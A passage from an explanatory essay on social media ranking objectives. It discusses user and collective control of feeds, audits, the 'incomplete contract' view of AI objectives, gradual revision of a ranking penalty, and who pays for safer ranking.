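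Designers could let users choose how their feeds are ranked. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. But few people change their settings. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72 percent of users hid the number of likes when they had to switch the setting on, while 35 percent left it on when it was the default. Whoever sets the default therefore decides for a large share of users. Letting users choose also doesn't protect other people, because someone who enjoys rumours about a minority can choose a feed full of them.

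Users could also decide together what the feed should favour. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a daily vote, which might favour local news, for example. A citizen panel drawn at random from the population would be slower but better informed, because its members would hear evidence before making recommendations. Either could give a default more legitimacy than a company can. Neither protects a small minority. A random panel of 100 people, for example, would have about two members from a group that makes up 2 percent of the population. The panel would have to be barred from overriding basic rights, or reserve places for the people most at risk.

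Outside audits can check whether a company is pursuing the objective it has announced. Researchers often need the company's permission to do this. Piccardi and colleagues showed that a browser extension can remove the need for permission, but only for people who don't use the app. An audit also can't determine whether the objective is good.

Designers may not need to choose a permanent replacement. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compared an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract, which can't cover everything that might happen. Suppose a contract pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and somebody then puts a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because law and custom fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase. They conclude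 that designers can't avoid gaps by writing longer objectives, and that AI systems need some way to draw on the laws and norms that people use to fill them.

A ranking formula can't interpret norms, so people have to fill the gaps by revising its objective as they see its effects. In the earlier example, harm rose from 4 to 8 when people responded more to heated posts. Raising the penalty from 4 to 12 would bring harm back to 4. If staff added 2 to the penalty each week, this would take four weeks. That might be acceptable for a feed that had become unpleasant, but it would be too slow for someone in the position of Meareg Amare, who was killed three weeks after the first post about him. Revision suits harms that build slowly and can be undone, but other harms need limits set in advance.

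### Who pays for a better objective?

Companies tend to keep changes that help the business. The survey on Reels raised engagement and became part of the ranking. Some of Facebook's restrictions on groups reduced growth, and the company dropped them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute observes that platforms often judge and reward their staff by engagement, so employees who propose a safer feed may put bonuses at risk. Paying safety teams by a different measure would help, but only if senior managers accept lower engagement when the two measures conflict.

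Cheng and colleagues list other ways to fund a network, including subscriptions, donations, public money and ownership by its members. Each would change whose approval the network needs. In Myanmar, a publicly funded network would have depended on the government. Donors could pay for moderators in languages that bring in little advertising, much as they paid for vaccines. The Burmese-speaking team in the earlier example would cost them $3 million a year. But Meta could easily afford that itself, and would have less reason to hire such a team if it expected donors to.
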